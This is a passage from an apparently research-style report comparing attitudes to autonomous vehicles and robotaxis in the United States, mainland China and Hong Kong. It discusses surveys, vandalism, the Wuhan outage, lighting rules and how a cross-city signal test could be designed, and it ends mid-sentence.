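Yu, Qu and Ge (2026), in *Humanization or Intellectualization?*, asked 347 drivers in China about two imaginary robot drivers. One, called ZX-21, was good at planning, memory and self-control. The other, called Q, could feel fear, pain and hunger. When the robots drove badly, the drivers were angrier with ZX-21 and more willing to retaliate against it. They also agreed more with excuses for mistreating it, with average scores of 2.52 for ZX-21 and 2.12 for Q on a six-point scale of moral disengagement. Each person judged both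 robots, which made the contrast obvious, and real cars don't claim to feel hunger. The study also didn't include a human driver for comparison, so it can't show whether people would treat Q as they would a person.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 604 people in the United States and 600 in Japan play cooperation games for real money with either a person or an AI. In one game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first got nothing. American participants cooperated less with the AI than with people, and felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. Japanese participants treated the two alike.

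The Chinese and Korean drivers who said they would bully autonomous cars are evidence against treating this as a Western habit that East Asians lack. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ too much. Karpus and colleagues had no Chinese participants.

In *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, Zhi and Zhou (2022) found that Chinese participants cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance than when they dealt with the other party directly. They also found that Chinese participants made more balanced choices than people in similar foreign studies, many of whom cooperated or betrayed completely. Zhi and Zhou attribute this to the Confucian doctrine of the mean, but a general preference for middle options, like the one researchers found on rating scales, could produce the same pattern.

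Evidence of what drivers actually do is scarcer. Liu cites a field experiment by Soni, Reddy and others in which drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car they believed was autonomous. Liu also cites a finding that more than 60% of autonomous-vehicle crashes were rear-end collisions, a far higher share than for ordinary cars. However, the drivers behind may not have expected the car to stop.

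### Attacks and objections in American cities

Hostility to Waymo's cars in the United States began before the company's commercial expansion. A 2018 headline from Arizona in Liu's slides is about a slashed tyre and a pointed gun. On a Saturday afternoon in July 2026, a bystander filmed a man attacking a Waymo car in East Hollywood. The police arrested him, and he faced possible vandalism charges, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). The video spread widely, and the gaming site Kotaku treated it as comedy in *Shirtless Man Starts Butlerian Jihad Against Waymo In East Hollywood* (Gach, 2026), a title that borrows the name of the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

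Vandalism is more serious when someone is inside the car. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports on a passenger in San Francisco who was stuck in a Waymo during an act of vandalism, when a human taxi driver might have driven away.

Officials' objections are mostly about traffic. Over the Fourth of July holiday, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked streets in San Francisco, and one drove over a lit firework and caught fire (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Mayor Daniel Lurie took the matter to the state, which licenses the cars. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

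Waymo's cars in Denver were egged around 30 times between the launch in September 2026 and early December. Police suspect a single man, so the incidents may not reflect wider hostility in the city. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the police weren't sure they could charge him with a crime.

### Taxi drivers' complaints in Wuhan

In Wuhan, the loudest objections came from professional drivers. In June 2024, when Apollo Go had more than 500 cars there, a local taxi company wrote to complain that robotaxis were "taking jobs from the grass roots". Four of its 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of falling income, according to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. Taxi drivers also petitioned the city's transport authority to limit the service.

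The dispute reached the whole country within days. NBC New York reported that July that Apollo Go had become one of the ten most popular topics on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and one hashtag was about whether driverless cars were stealing taxi drivers' livelihoods. Fortune (2024) quotes a resident who wanted the government to "balance jobs and tech". Residents nicknamed the cars "silly radishes", a play on the service's Chinese name, because they were slow and didn't react as a person would. South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future* includes a taxi driver's account of a robotaxi that got stuck halfway through a U-turn because it needed to reverse but cars were queued behind it.

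At that point the robotaxis can't have taken much business, since Wuhan had 18,000 licensed taxis as well as the ride-hailing cars. Drivers were already under pressure from one another. China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, according to Inquirer. *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace* (Wu and Wang, 2024) quotes one of them, a 36-year-old in Wuhan who had started driving when construction work became scarce, as saying that "everyone will go hungry". He feared that there would be fewer jobs of last resort, which would be a reasonable fear in any country with so many people competing for fares.

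### The Wuhan breakdown of March 2026

The system failure that stopped Apollo Go's cars on 31 March began at about 9 p.m. Some passengers got out in the middle of traffic, others were stuck on an expressway, and there were minor collisions, according to Caixin Global (2026). One man spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road with trucks speeding past on both sides. He told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that the SOS system was useless, and he filmed his calls to the number on the rear-seat screen being cut off.

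Chinese journalists were openly critical. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, suggested that failures of a whole fleet may be harder for operators to handle than isolated accidents. The national government went further than its American counterparts did after comparable breakdowns. It held back new permits and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The freeze also affected Pony.ai and WeRide, whose cars had not broken down.

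The Edge Singapore compares the breakdown with one in San Francisco in late 2025, when a power cut stalled a number of Waymo's cars and stranded passengers. The two events would suit a comparison of public reaction, because the same thing happened to riders in both cities within about four months. However, no pollster seems to have asked people in both cities the same questions before and after.

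### Hong Kong's quiet trials

No published study seems to have measured how Hong Kong residents feel about the trial cars, and a lack of trouble on the streets would be weak evidence of their views. Even if nobody had attacked a trial car in the 240,000 kilometres logged by July 2026, the true rate could still be as high as one attack every 80,000 kilometres. This follows from the statistical rule of three, which says that if an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, its true rate could be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles (6.4 million kilometres) a week, so that rate would mean about 80 attacks on them every week. Most of the trial cars also have a backup operator on board, which probably discourages attacks, and they don't yet take fares from Hong Kong's taxi drivers.

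### Comparing the incidents

Reporters and the public can learn about incidents more easily in some places than in others. The Denver figure comes from a police report that a newspaper obtained, and American safety recalls are public. On the mainland, the authorities control the news media and can have posts removed. In May 2024 Baidu said it had reported social-media misinformation about Apollo Go to the police, according to Digital Watch's *Driverless taxis gain traction in Wuhan amid controversy and competition*, which may discourage people from posting about robotaxi problems. However, the Chinese press published the passenger's account of the failed SOS calls and the taxi company's letter, so a lack of reported attacks on the mainland would be weak evidence that they are rare.

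Protest rules also affect how people object. Mainland organisers need police permission to demonstrate and rarely get it. In Hong Kong the police can object to a march in advance, and large protests have all but ended since Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. One would expect angry Wuhan taxi drivers to petition the transport authority whatever their culture, and in San Francisco they might have picketed. Protest rules explain less about attacks on cars, because vandalism is illegal in all three places.

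Unequal reporting may also change what people think of the cars. If Americans mostly read about victims and mainlanders mostly read statistics, the effect Wong measured would make Americans rate the cars as less safe by 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. That is a quarter to a third of the shift needed to explain the 2017 gap between American and Chinese drivers on road safety. This is a rough guess, because Wong measured the effect of one invented article on British and Hong Kong drivers, which might fade within a day or build up over years of similar articles.

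Waymo and Baidu could supply much better figures. Their cars constantly film their surroundings, so Waymo could count attacks and dangerous cut-ins per million kilometres in Phoenix, and Baidu could do so in Wuhan using the same definitions. Neither company seems to publish such a count.

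## Is culture the reason for the differences?

Shared Chinese heritage can't be the main reason for the gaps in the polls, because Hong Kong residents' opinions of fully autonomous cars are much closer to those of Americans than to those of mainlanders. Differences in income and road safety fit the pattern better. Values may still explain part of the mainland's enthusiasm, since Chinese and American respondents also want different things from AI in general. Nobody has measured all these factors in the same people in all three places, so the evidence weakens some explanations but doesn't show how much each of the others contributes.

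### What people want from AI

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a distinction from cultural psychology. People with an independent view of the self see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to shape them, while people with an interdependent view see themselves as connected to others and adjust to the situation. The researchers expected people with an independent view to want control over AI, and those with an interdependent view to want a connection to it.

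A pilot survey tested whether the groups held these views. In it, 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people saw seven pictures, ranging from the environment strongly influencing the person (1) to the person strongly influencing the environment (7). When asked for their ideal, European Americans averaged 4.47 and Chinese respondents averaged 3.62.

In the main survey, 348 people each read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that spots faults on an assembly line. They then rated two things from 1 to 5.

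| How important is it for people to ... | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| control what the AI does | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| feel a connection with the AI | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |

A tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain this, because it would have raised both Chinese scores. The Chinese participants were younger and more often men, but the differences remained after controlling for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. When respondents chose between pairs of descriptions, 76% of the Chinese preferred an AI with autonomy to one with little, compared with 28% of the European Americans.

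The finding that mainlanders mind less about being in control doesn't carry over well to self-driving cars, so it may not explain why they like these cars. None of the six systems was a car, and someone who doesn't mind who controls the heating may still want to be able to brake a car. In the 2019 poll by Kennedys, 89% of mainland respondents wanted motorists to be able to take control, about the same as in the United States.

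### Traffic cameras with and without AI

*AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied attitudes to traffic surveillance, a technology more closely related to cars. Its online survey had 601 valid responses, with 197 from China, 201 from Europe and 203 from the United States, and no separate Hong Kong group. Each respondent rated ordinary cameras watched by human operators, cameras whose footage an AI analyses for violations, and AI cameras that also show offenders' faces, names and ID details on a roadside screen. The table gives average acceptance on a seven-point scale, adjusted for age and gender.

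| Acceptance of ... | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI cameras | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI cameras with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Adding AI to cameras lowered American acceptance by more than a point but did not change Chinese acceptance. Chinese respondents also saw no more risk in AI cameras than in ordinary ones, while Americans' risk ratings rose from 4.12 to 4.98.

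The first row of the table, on ordinary cameras, is the most useful for explaining the gap. If collectivism made people accept surveillance for the common good, Chinese respondents should have accepted ordinary cameras more readily too. A habit of giving high ratings would also have shown up there. The difference seems to be about AI, which agrees with Ge and colleagues' results.

But the survey can't show that the attitude to AI is cultural. The researchers suggest that people everywhere have had decades to get used to ordinary cameras, while AI is more familiar in China from payments and policing. They didn't measure familiarity, however. They also recruited partly by asking participants to pass the survey on, and collected no information on education, so the three groups may differ in ways that age and gender don't capture.

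### Hong Kong as the test case

If shared heritage drove attitudes, Hong Kong and Shenzhen should have similar ones, but in 2022 CityUHK found a gap of almost 45 points between them on whether the technology is safe. Shenzhen may be a poor match for Hong Kong, since most of its residents or their parents came from other parts of China and speak Mandarin rather than Cantonese. But Kennedys sampled the mainland as a whole and still found a 40-point gap with Hong Kong on driverless taxis.

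The gap also extends beyond cars. The Standard's *Mainland GBA consumers show greater trust in AI than Hong Kong peers* reports on a survey of over 1,500 consumers by the accounting firm KPMG and the standards body GS1 Hong Kong. Nearly six in ten respondents in mainland cities near Hong Kong, including Shenzhen and Guangzhou, believed that AI would improve shopping and services, compared with 28% in Hong Kong. Half of the Hong Kong respondents worried about losing human contact, compared with a third of those on the mainland. Hong Kong's steep, crowded streets can hardly explain doubts about AI in shops.

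Each explanation predicts where Hong Kong should fall between the United States and mainland China. But on driverless taxis, Hong Kong came 10 points below the United States and far below the mainland.

| Explanation | Where Hong Kong should be | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared heritage | Close to the mainland | No |
| Collectivism, on Hofstede's original scores | Close to the mainland | No |
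| Attachment to driving | Between the two | No |
| National income | Much closer to the United States | Yes |
| Danger on the roads | Below the United States | Yes |

There are only six ways to rank three places, so an explanation could easily fit by chance. The last two rows need evidence from more countries.

### Income and road deaths

That support comes from a survey of 18,631 drivers in 17 countries, run in 2019 and early 2020 for L3Pilot, a research project funded by the European Union. The drivers said whether they planned to use a Level 3 car on motorways, in traffic jams, on urban roads or for parking. *Drivers' Intentions to Use Different Functionalities of Conditionally Automated Cars* (Louw, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) compared each country's average answers with its gross domestic product (GDP) per person. The rank correlation was −0.912, where −1 would mean that poorer countries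 always had keener drivers. A country's rank for keenness was typically about two places from the rank its income would predict.

China ranked about sixth from the bottom in income among the 17 countries surveyed, and the United States was the richest. Unless China was one of the exceptions to the pattern, its drivers were about as enthusiastic as one would expect at its level of income, and their enthusiasm needs no explanation specific to China. Hong Kong wasn't in the survey, but its income per person was nearly five times the mainland's, so the pattern would place it near the reluctant end.

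Drivers were also keener on automation in countries with more road deaths (a correlation of 0.735). Louw and colleagues suggest that people used to dangerous roads may see less extra risk in automation, or may hope that it will make the roads safer. The World Health Organization estimated at the time that about 18 people per 100,000 died on the roads each year in China and 12 in the United States, while Hong Kong had fewer than two. The three places ranked in the same order on Kennedys' question about driverless taxis.

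Poorer countries also tend to have more dangerous roads, so income and road safety are hard to separate as explanations. Income is also linked to culture, because richer countries tend to score as more individualist. Hong Kong helps distinguish the effects of income and culture because it is rich but scored as strongly collectivist on Hofstede's original index. Opinions of fully autonomous cars there are what its income would predict.

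### Age and car ownership

Age doesn't explain the gaps between places. Louw and colleagues found that American drivers' intention to use the cars fell steadily with age. In China, drivers aged 18 to 29 were the least keen on every function except parking, and those in their thirties and fifties were the keenest. Hong Kong has an older population than the other two places, but in 2019 its older adults were no more opposed to full autonomy than its younger ones.

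Car ownership seems a more promising explanation, but the Hong Kong and American responses give it little support. Kennedys' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars* contrasts Britain's attachment to motoring with places that have a shorter history of car ownership, where far more people expect a working network of autonomous vehicles by 2039. Someone who has never loved driving gives up less when a computer takes over. Yet the Hong Kong and American respondents supported full autonomy almost equally. Only 69% of the Hong Kong respondents held a driving licence, against 92% of the Americans.

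The benefits people expect from autonomous vehicles may matter more than what they would give up. When asked which benefits were significant, 49% of mainland respondents chose fewer accidents and 49% chose being able to travel when tired or unwell. In Hong Kong, no more than 27% chose any one benefit. People there have less need for a car that can take them home when they are tired, because public transport already does.

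### Rides and news reports

Direct experience can't explain the gaps of 2017 to 2019, since hardly anyone could ride in a driverless car then. It can't explain much of the 2022 gap between Hong Kong and Shenzhen either. In the American survey of early 2026, the share of people who would be comfortable riding alone in an autonomous vehicle was 51 points higher among those who had already ridden in one. Even if the ride caused that whole difference, and none of it came from keener people being more likely to try one, nearly nine in ten Shenzhen residents would have needed a ride by October 2022 to produce the city's 45-point lead over Hong Kong.

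Experience with driver aids, such as adaptive cruise control, is more common than experience with autonomous vehicles. Louw and colleagues found that people whose cars had these aids were keener on automation. But the link held mostly in richer countries, so it can't explain enthusiasm in poorer ones.

Media coverage probably contributes to the differences. The effect Wong found from the wording of one news report is about a seventh of the shift needed to explain the gap between Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Years of favourable coverage could add up to more, but nobody seems to have compared what people in the three places read about autonomous vehicles with what they think of them.

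### Trust in government and official endorsement

The mainland government promotes autonomous driving as a national industry, and people who trust the government may trust the cars too. Hong Kong's government also promotes the technology, but many residents lost confidence in the government during the mass protests that began in June 2019. Kennedys finished its fieldwork on 3 June, days before the largest marches, so the protests can't have caused the reluctance it recorded. However, distrust may have been building for years.

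Singapore is roughly comparable to Hong Kong in wealth, heritage and law, but Singaporeans generally report much more trust in their government than Hong Kongers do. In Kennedys' poll, 45% of Singaporeans supported full autonomy, compared with 34% in Hong Kong. This fits the explanation that trust in government affects support, but the two cities also differ in many other ways.

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Top-down norms and psychological empowerment*, looked at endorsement more directly by surveying 412 people in China in June 2024. They compared two kinds of social pressure: subjective norms, which are what a person thinks others expect or approve of, and personal norms, which are a person's own sense of duty, such as feeling obliged to support new technology. They linked both to understanding the cars better, enjoying them and gaining practical benefits from them, three feelings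 they call empowerment. Subjective norms predicted all three more strongly, with standardised effects of about 0.56, compared with 0.15 to 0.34 for personal norms. Of the three feelings, gaining practical benefits had the strongest link with acceptance (0.52).

Liao and colleagues attribute the strength of subjective norms to a "top-down" culture in which government and society guide people's views, but their data can't show this. Only one of the four questions on subjective norms mentions the government, and it also mentions company publicity. The others cover support from family and friends, legal and moral support, and whether the cars have a great future, which is close to asking whether people accept them. About 90% of the sample scored high on acceptance and 83% already had experience of the technology, so it included few sceptics. The study also had no comparison country where government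 guidance might have mattered less.

Mainland respondents may also be reluctant to criticise something the state supports. The traffic camera survey gives a little evidence against this. Chinese authorities have displayed jaywalkers' faces on public screens, but Chinese respondents accepted that practice significantly less than they accepted AI cameras alone.

### Do the same motives work everywhere?

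Testing the claim that other people's approval matters more in collectivist China would require comparing motives across countries. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, used the L3Pilot data to model what makes people intend to use a Level 3 car. The final sample of 18,603 drivers included 1,003 people in China and a similar number in the United States, but none in Hong Kong.

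| Predictor of intention to use | Direct effect (standardised) |
|---|---|
| Expecting the car to be useful | 0.382 |
| Approval of people who matter to the respondent | 0.331 |
| Expecting to enjoy it | 0.185 |
| Expecting it to be easy to use | 0.054 |
| Having the knowledge and support to use it | 0.028 |
| Number of driver aids used before | 0.028 |
| Age | −0.023 |
| Being a woman | −0.030 |

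An effect of 0.382 means that someone one standard deviation higher on usefulness is 0.382 standard deviations higher on intention, with everything else in the table equal. Other people's approval was also associated with expecting the car to be useful, enjoyable and easy to use. Including these indirect effects, approval had a total effect of 0.825, the largest of all. It is hard to treat approval as a specially Chinese motive when it was this important in a sample in which about half the drivers were European.

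Saravanos fitted one model to the data from all 17 countries together, so it doesn't show whether the motives are the same in each country. If drivers in India rate both usefulness and intention higher than drivers in Finland, the pooled data will link the two even if they are unrelated within each country. Comparison with an earlier study weakly suggests that motives do vary. Among 9,118 drivers in eight European countries, enjoyment was one of the three strongest predictors, along with approval and usefulness, but in the 17 countries it came well behind the other two.

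The model accounts for 82.7% of the variation in intention, but this is less impressive than it sounds because some of the scales overlap heavily. Saravanos tested whether the scales measured distinct concepts, using a ratio that approaches 1 when two scales measure the same thing. The ratio was 0.966 for usefulness and intention, and 0.950 for approval and intention. To a large extent, the model shows that people who like the idea of the car like most things about it. Saravanos also notes that the survey didn't directly measure media coverage, regulation or traffic conditions, and recommends that future studies test for measurement invariance across countries.

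### Why an average isn't a trait

Even where culture does shift a group's average, that average is a poor predictor of any one person's view. In Ge and colleagues' survey, Chinese respondents rated control over AI 0.49 points lower than European Americans did, but people within each group typically differed from the group's average by about 0.9 points. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would care less about control than a randomly chosen European American in about 65% of pairs, and more in the other 35%. For connection, where the gap was much larger, the figures are 79% and 21%. Cultural group, age, sex, income and familiarity with AI together accounted for less than 7% of the variation in how much people cared about control.

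A pattern across countries can reverse among individuals within them. On average, people in poorer countries are keener on automation, but Liao and colleagues cite several studies in which richer individuals were more willing to use or pay for it. Using the national pattern to predict individuals' attitudes, for example by expecting low earners in Los Angeles to be the most eager customers, is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy.

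### The case for culture

The Hong Kong argument arguably treats culture as ancestry. More than 150 years of British rule, different schools and an open internet gave people in Hong Kong their own expectations about machines and authority, and those are culture too. But if culture includes law, media and schooling, then every difference between Hong Kong and Shenzhen is cultural, and the cultural explanation is hard to test against the others.

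Comparisons between groups in the same country better support a cultural explanation. African Americans and European Americans share a federal government and a national economy, but African Americans rated connection with AI 0.52 points higher, and the difference held after controls for age, sex, income and familiarity. National wealth can't explain that difference. Something about the groups' different histories and communities probably does, which is close to what most people mean by culture.

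Japan and South Korea also help separate the effect of culture from that of income. Based on their high incomes, we would expect people there to be less comfortable with driverless cars, but they were unusually comfortable with them in the International Social Survey Programme.

Attitudes in Hong Kong don't always match those in the United States. In Kennedys' poll, Hong Kong respondents were at least as keen on partly automated vehicles as mainlanders were, and far keener than Americans. People in Hong Kong may share mainlanders' general liking for new technology, but not when no human can step in. Kim and Wang suggest collectivism as a possible reason for regional differences in their crash experiment.

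Most likely, culture affects how warmly people feel about AI, while the size of the gap in attitudes toward robotaxis depends more on local conditions, such as how dangerous the roads are and what the cars would replace.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Such a study would need to ask each participant in all three places about their values, income, rides in autonomous vehicles, news sources, driving and trust in government, and use anchoring vignettes to correct for different standards. The explanations would still be hard to separate, because mainlanders differ from Americans on nearly all of these factors at once.

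Surveying Hong Kong's many mainland-born residents could help separate the effects of upbringing from those of current law, news and streets. If upbringing shapes attitudes, recent arrivals should answer like people in Shenzhen, and people who came as small children should answer like those born in Hong Kong. If current surroundings matter more, opinions should change with years of residence, whatever the age at arrival. People who move may already differ from those who stay, so researchers would also need to survey people on the mainland who have applied to move but haven't yet left.

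Endorsement is easier to test because researchers can assign it at random. Half the respondents in each place could read that the government had approved a robotaxi service, and the other half that an independent laboratory had. The study would need about 784 people per version in each place, or some 4,700 in all (a quarter of the L3Pilot sample), to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two places in how much the wording changed people's answers.

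Hong Kong will also provide a natural experiment if its railway company opens the driverless link between two stations in 2027 as planned. The opening would give residents more chance to ride in a driverless vehicle, while their heritage and income would hardly change that year. Surveys before and after the opening would show how much of Hong Kong's reluctance comes from unfamiliarity, if the same questions were also asked in Shenzhen and in an American city without robotaxis.

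Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus have already made this kind of measurement on real roads. For *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025), they had 33 pedestrians encounter working robotaxis at junctions without traffic signals. *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied passengers after their first fully driverless ride. Repeating both studies in Phoenix and on the new Hong Kong link would show whether the same encounter changes people's attitudes by the same amount in each place.

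## How should autonomous cars be designed and tested for different populations?

Carmakers could probably use the same basic lights and symbols in the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China, and adapt the language, the driving style and some of the extra information for each place. American and Chinese regulators are moving towards the same blue-green lamp to show that a car is driving itself, but neither has settled on a signal to show that the car is about to stop. Nobody has run a test large enough to show whether any signal works equally well in all three places. The case for letting cars follow local moral preferences is weaker, partly because most people in every country the Moral Machine ranked lean the same way.

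### One interface or several?

With a single standard signal, people have to learn only one signal and regulators have to check only one design. But the standard may suit the people who wrote it better than anyone else, as may have happened in Shanghai with signals developed in Germany.

Wesseling proposes a compromise in which every car has the same hardware and the software changes what it shows in each country. Displays would be the core of the system, perhaps with light strips and sound. She rejects fully local hardware as impractical because cars may cross borders. Her common baseline also includes augmented reality and lights set into the road, so a carmaker would depend on pedestrians to own the right glasses and on city governments to install the lights.

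The system would also stay dark most of the time.

| Scene | What the car would show |
|---|---|
| Clear | Nothing beyond its ordinary lights and movement |
| Ambiguous | A coloured symbol: a traffic-sign figure for pedestrians, a road marking for drivers |
| Urgent or dangerous | The symbol and a sound |

Keeping the display off in clear scenes avoids showing people information they don't need. It also fits the results from Shanghai, where signals seem to have helped mainly in the car park.

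It is difficult for the car to judge which scenes a pedestrian will find ambiguous. Whether a zebra crossing is ambiguous depends on whether drivers in that city usually stop at it, so the rule for turning on the display would have to be local. A dark display could also mislead people. Someone who has learned that a stopping car shows a walking figure may think a car without one is driving on, and wait even though it has already given way. This would delay them by only a few seconds. Choosing a symbol for each kind of road user is even harder at a busy junction, where a pedestrian and a driver look at the same car at the same moment. Wesseling's four studies tested only parts of this system.

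A robotaxi that stays inside its approved area will still meet pedestrians from elsewhere. Mainlanders make tens of millions of visits to Hong Kong every year, and a signal tuned to people who grew up in Kowloon would not help a visitor from Shenzhen. This is a good reason to keep the main message, that the car is giving way, the same everywhere, and to localise only the extras, such as the speed readout that Chinese participants liked and Americans cared little about. Hong Kong drivers have been able to take their own cars into Guangdong under a permit scheme since 2023, and the software in those cars could switch settings at the border.

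There is less reason to vary the design inside the car by place, since riders everywhere probably want to know why the car has stopped and how to get help. Shanghai's testing rules, in force since 30 October 2026, require a company to send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the country's rules. A screen in the car could count down those 15 minutes.

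Driving style is the exception, because a smooth ride in Wuhan can require different software from one in Phoenix. But a car that learns to force its way into traffic makes the local traffic a little worse, and a company whose software deliberately bends a traffic rule will struggle to defend itself after a crash.

### What the rules allow

Rule-makers have concentrated on signalling that the car is driving itself, a simpler message than "I am stopping". On 20 October 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory lighting standard that provides for a blue-green marker lamp. According to 新华网's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026), all the lamps would come on when a system of Level 3 or higher takes over and go out when it hands back control. Cars without such a system could not carry them. The lamps would be optional for cars that have one, according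 to 消费日报's *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来新国标 拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯 新标准建议自2028年1月1日起实施* (2026). The public can comment until 19 December, and the proposed starting date is 1 January 2028.

The draft follows problems with earlier lights. In 2022 the carmaker Li Auto introduced blue lights to show that a driver aid was in use, and other companies copied them, although the existing standard allows only white, red, yellow and amber signals, according to Sixth Tone. In July 2026 several carmakers heard that they would have to stop using the lights on Level 2 cars. A state-affiliated standards institute then said that the lights dazzle people at night and that other drivers take advantage of them to cut in front of the cars or follow too closely (上海证券报's *汽车自动驾驶系统标志灯将有统一标尺* (2026)).

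The best argument against marker lamps of any colour is that they make autonomous cars easy to pick out, and Chinese and Korean drivers said they would bully an autonomous car more readily than they would a human driver.

The argument for marker lamps is that other people need to know who is responsible. A police officer who sees somebody asleep at the wheel has to decide whether that person should be watching the road. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, the legal scholar Smith describes finding turquoise lights on Level 2 cars in a Chinese shopping mall, and argues that the colour becomes useless once such cars carry it. The Chinese ban on marker lamps below Level 3 would deal with this problem.

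China also surveyed the public and gave the results to a United Nations task force in November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle rules, summarises them. Of 4,865 respondents in 26 provinces, 83.6% supported marker lamps on self-driving cars, but only 26.1% would pay more for the car. On seeing a self-driving vehicle, 72.3% of pedestrians hesitated, 78.1% of cyclists agreed that they would slow down and 64.0% of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to keep away.

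The drivers' answer is hard to reconcile with the complaint about cutting in. Most drivers may keep their distance while a minority cuts in, or people may say they are more considerate than they are. The pedestrians may hesitate out of sensible caution or confusion, and a survey can't show which.

In the United States the lamps would also be optional. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes the proposal that NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, drafted in October 2026. A car could have four to eight cyan lamps, which would light steadily and only while nobody is expected to watch the road. The idea goes back to Mercedes-Benz, which tried turquoise lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025.

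The UN task force is working on an international regulation with the same colour, but its details have changed during 2026. In June the draft specifications made front and rear lamps compulsory, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a September working draft by an international group of lighting experts, has requirements only for cars whose makers choose to fit the lamps. It also includes a tentative statement that countries may still prohibit them. The task force was due to discuss further comments on 26 November. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the 1958 agreement under which the UN issues such regulations, so each will write its own rule. Hong Kong seems to have no rule on marker lamps, though its driverless test cars must carry a sign.

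The three sets of rules may therefore agree on colour by about 2028, but they will not necessarily help a pedestrian decide whether to cross. Smith notes that a UN road-safety forum recommends that cars at Levels 4 and 5 make both their status and their intention clear. A marker lamp shows only the status, and a pedestrian could mistake a steady cyan light for a signal that the car will stop.

Several of the intention signals that researchers have tested would break the new rules. Colley and colleagues used a pulsing cyan strip to show that a car was yielding, but the American lamps must be steady, and a September proposal to the UN task force also rules out flashing (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026)). The Chinese draft forbids lamps from displaying text, apart from illuminated logos, or forming faces or other humanlike figures with an expression (每日经济新闻's *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯*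 (2026)), so it would prohibit both the message "You can cross" and Wesseling's smiling face.

News accounts differ on whether the Chinese draft would allow the walking figure, which did best in her studies. According to 消费日报, a car on a public road may use only the lights that the standard lists. According to 每日经济新闻, that restriction applies only while the automated system is off, which would let a robotaxi show a symbol while it drives itself. A carmaker planning a display for the mainland should check the legal text before spending money on it. Driving Vision News reports that an earlier Chinese revision allowed signals projected onto the road, so Wesseling's road marking might be allowed if the new standard keeps that permission.

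European-style rules could become stricter too. A UN working group on lighting has proposed that regulators refuse any device the installation rules don't name, except warning lamps and new technologies approved through a special procedure (UNECE). This would protect people from a confusing mixture of lights, but it would also slow the introduction of better signals and make it harder to test on the street which signals work better.

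### Testing a signal in three places

Suppose a company wants to know whether a walking figure works as well in Wuhan and Hong Kong as in Phoenix.

A test that compares cities first needs scenes that mean the same thing in each city, even if they look different. Researchers can show local people each street with an approaching car and no signal, then ask who should go first and who would. Scenes that get similar answers in all three cities go into the main test. This excludes some situations that are typical of one place, so it's worth keeping one or two of those to analyse separately.

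For Hong Kong, the team then has to rebuild the street with traffic on the left. Flipping the video is not enough, because that would also reverse the shop signs and number plates. The change is easy to make in a virtual scene, but a filmed study means shooting in Hong Kong. Every site should use the same headsets, because Colley and colleagues got different results with a headset than with a browser.

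Researchers should recruit locally and include people who walk everywhere and never drive. They should record whether participants have ridden in robotaxis or lived where they operate and, in Hong Kong, also where participants were born and when they arrived. They shouldn't exclude people whose values look untypical of their country, as Wesseling did. Instructions need the same translation checks as any cross-national survey.

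Each participant should encounter equal numbers of cars that stop and cars that don't. If every car stopped, a participant could score perfectly by always trusting the car. The headset records whether and when each person steps off the kerb, and participants give ratings afterwards. Ratings alone could fail to show a preference for signals, as they did among Wesseling's Chinese participants. One group should see only the steady blue-green lamp, to test whether people misread it as a sign that the car will stop.

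#### Testing the difference itself

The company should estimate the signal's benefit in each place and compare the two benefits directly. The researchers in the three-city experiment instead analysed each country separately. For example, if the signal raises the share of correct decisions from 60% to 85% in Phoenix and from 65% to 75% in Wuhan, the benefits are 25 and 10 percentage points, a difference of 15.

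Each of the four shares comes with its own random error, and the errors add up. If each person gives one answer, there are *n* people in each of the four groups and the shares are near 70%, the standard error of the difference is

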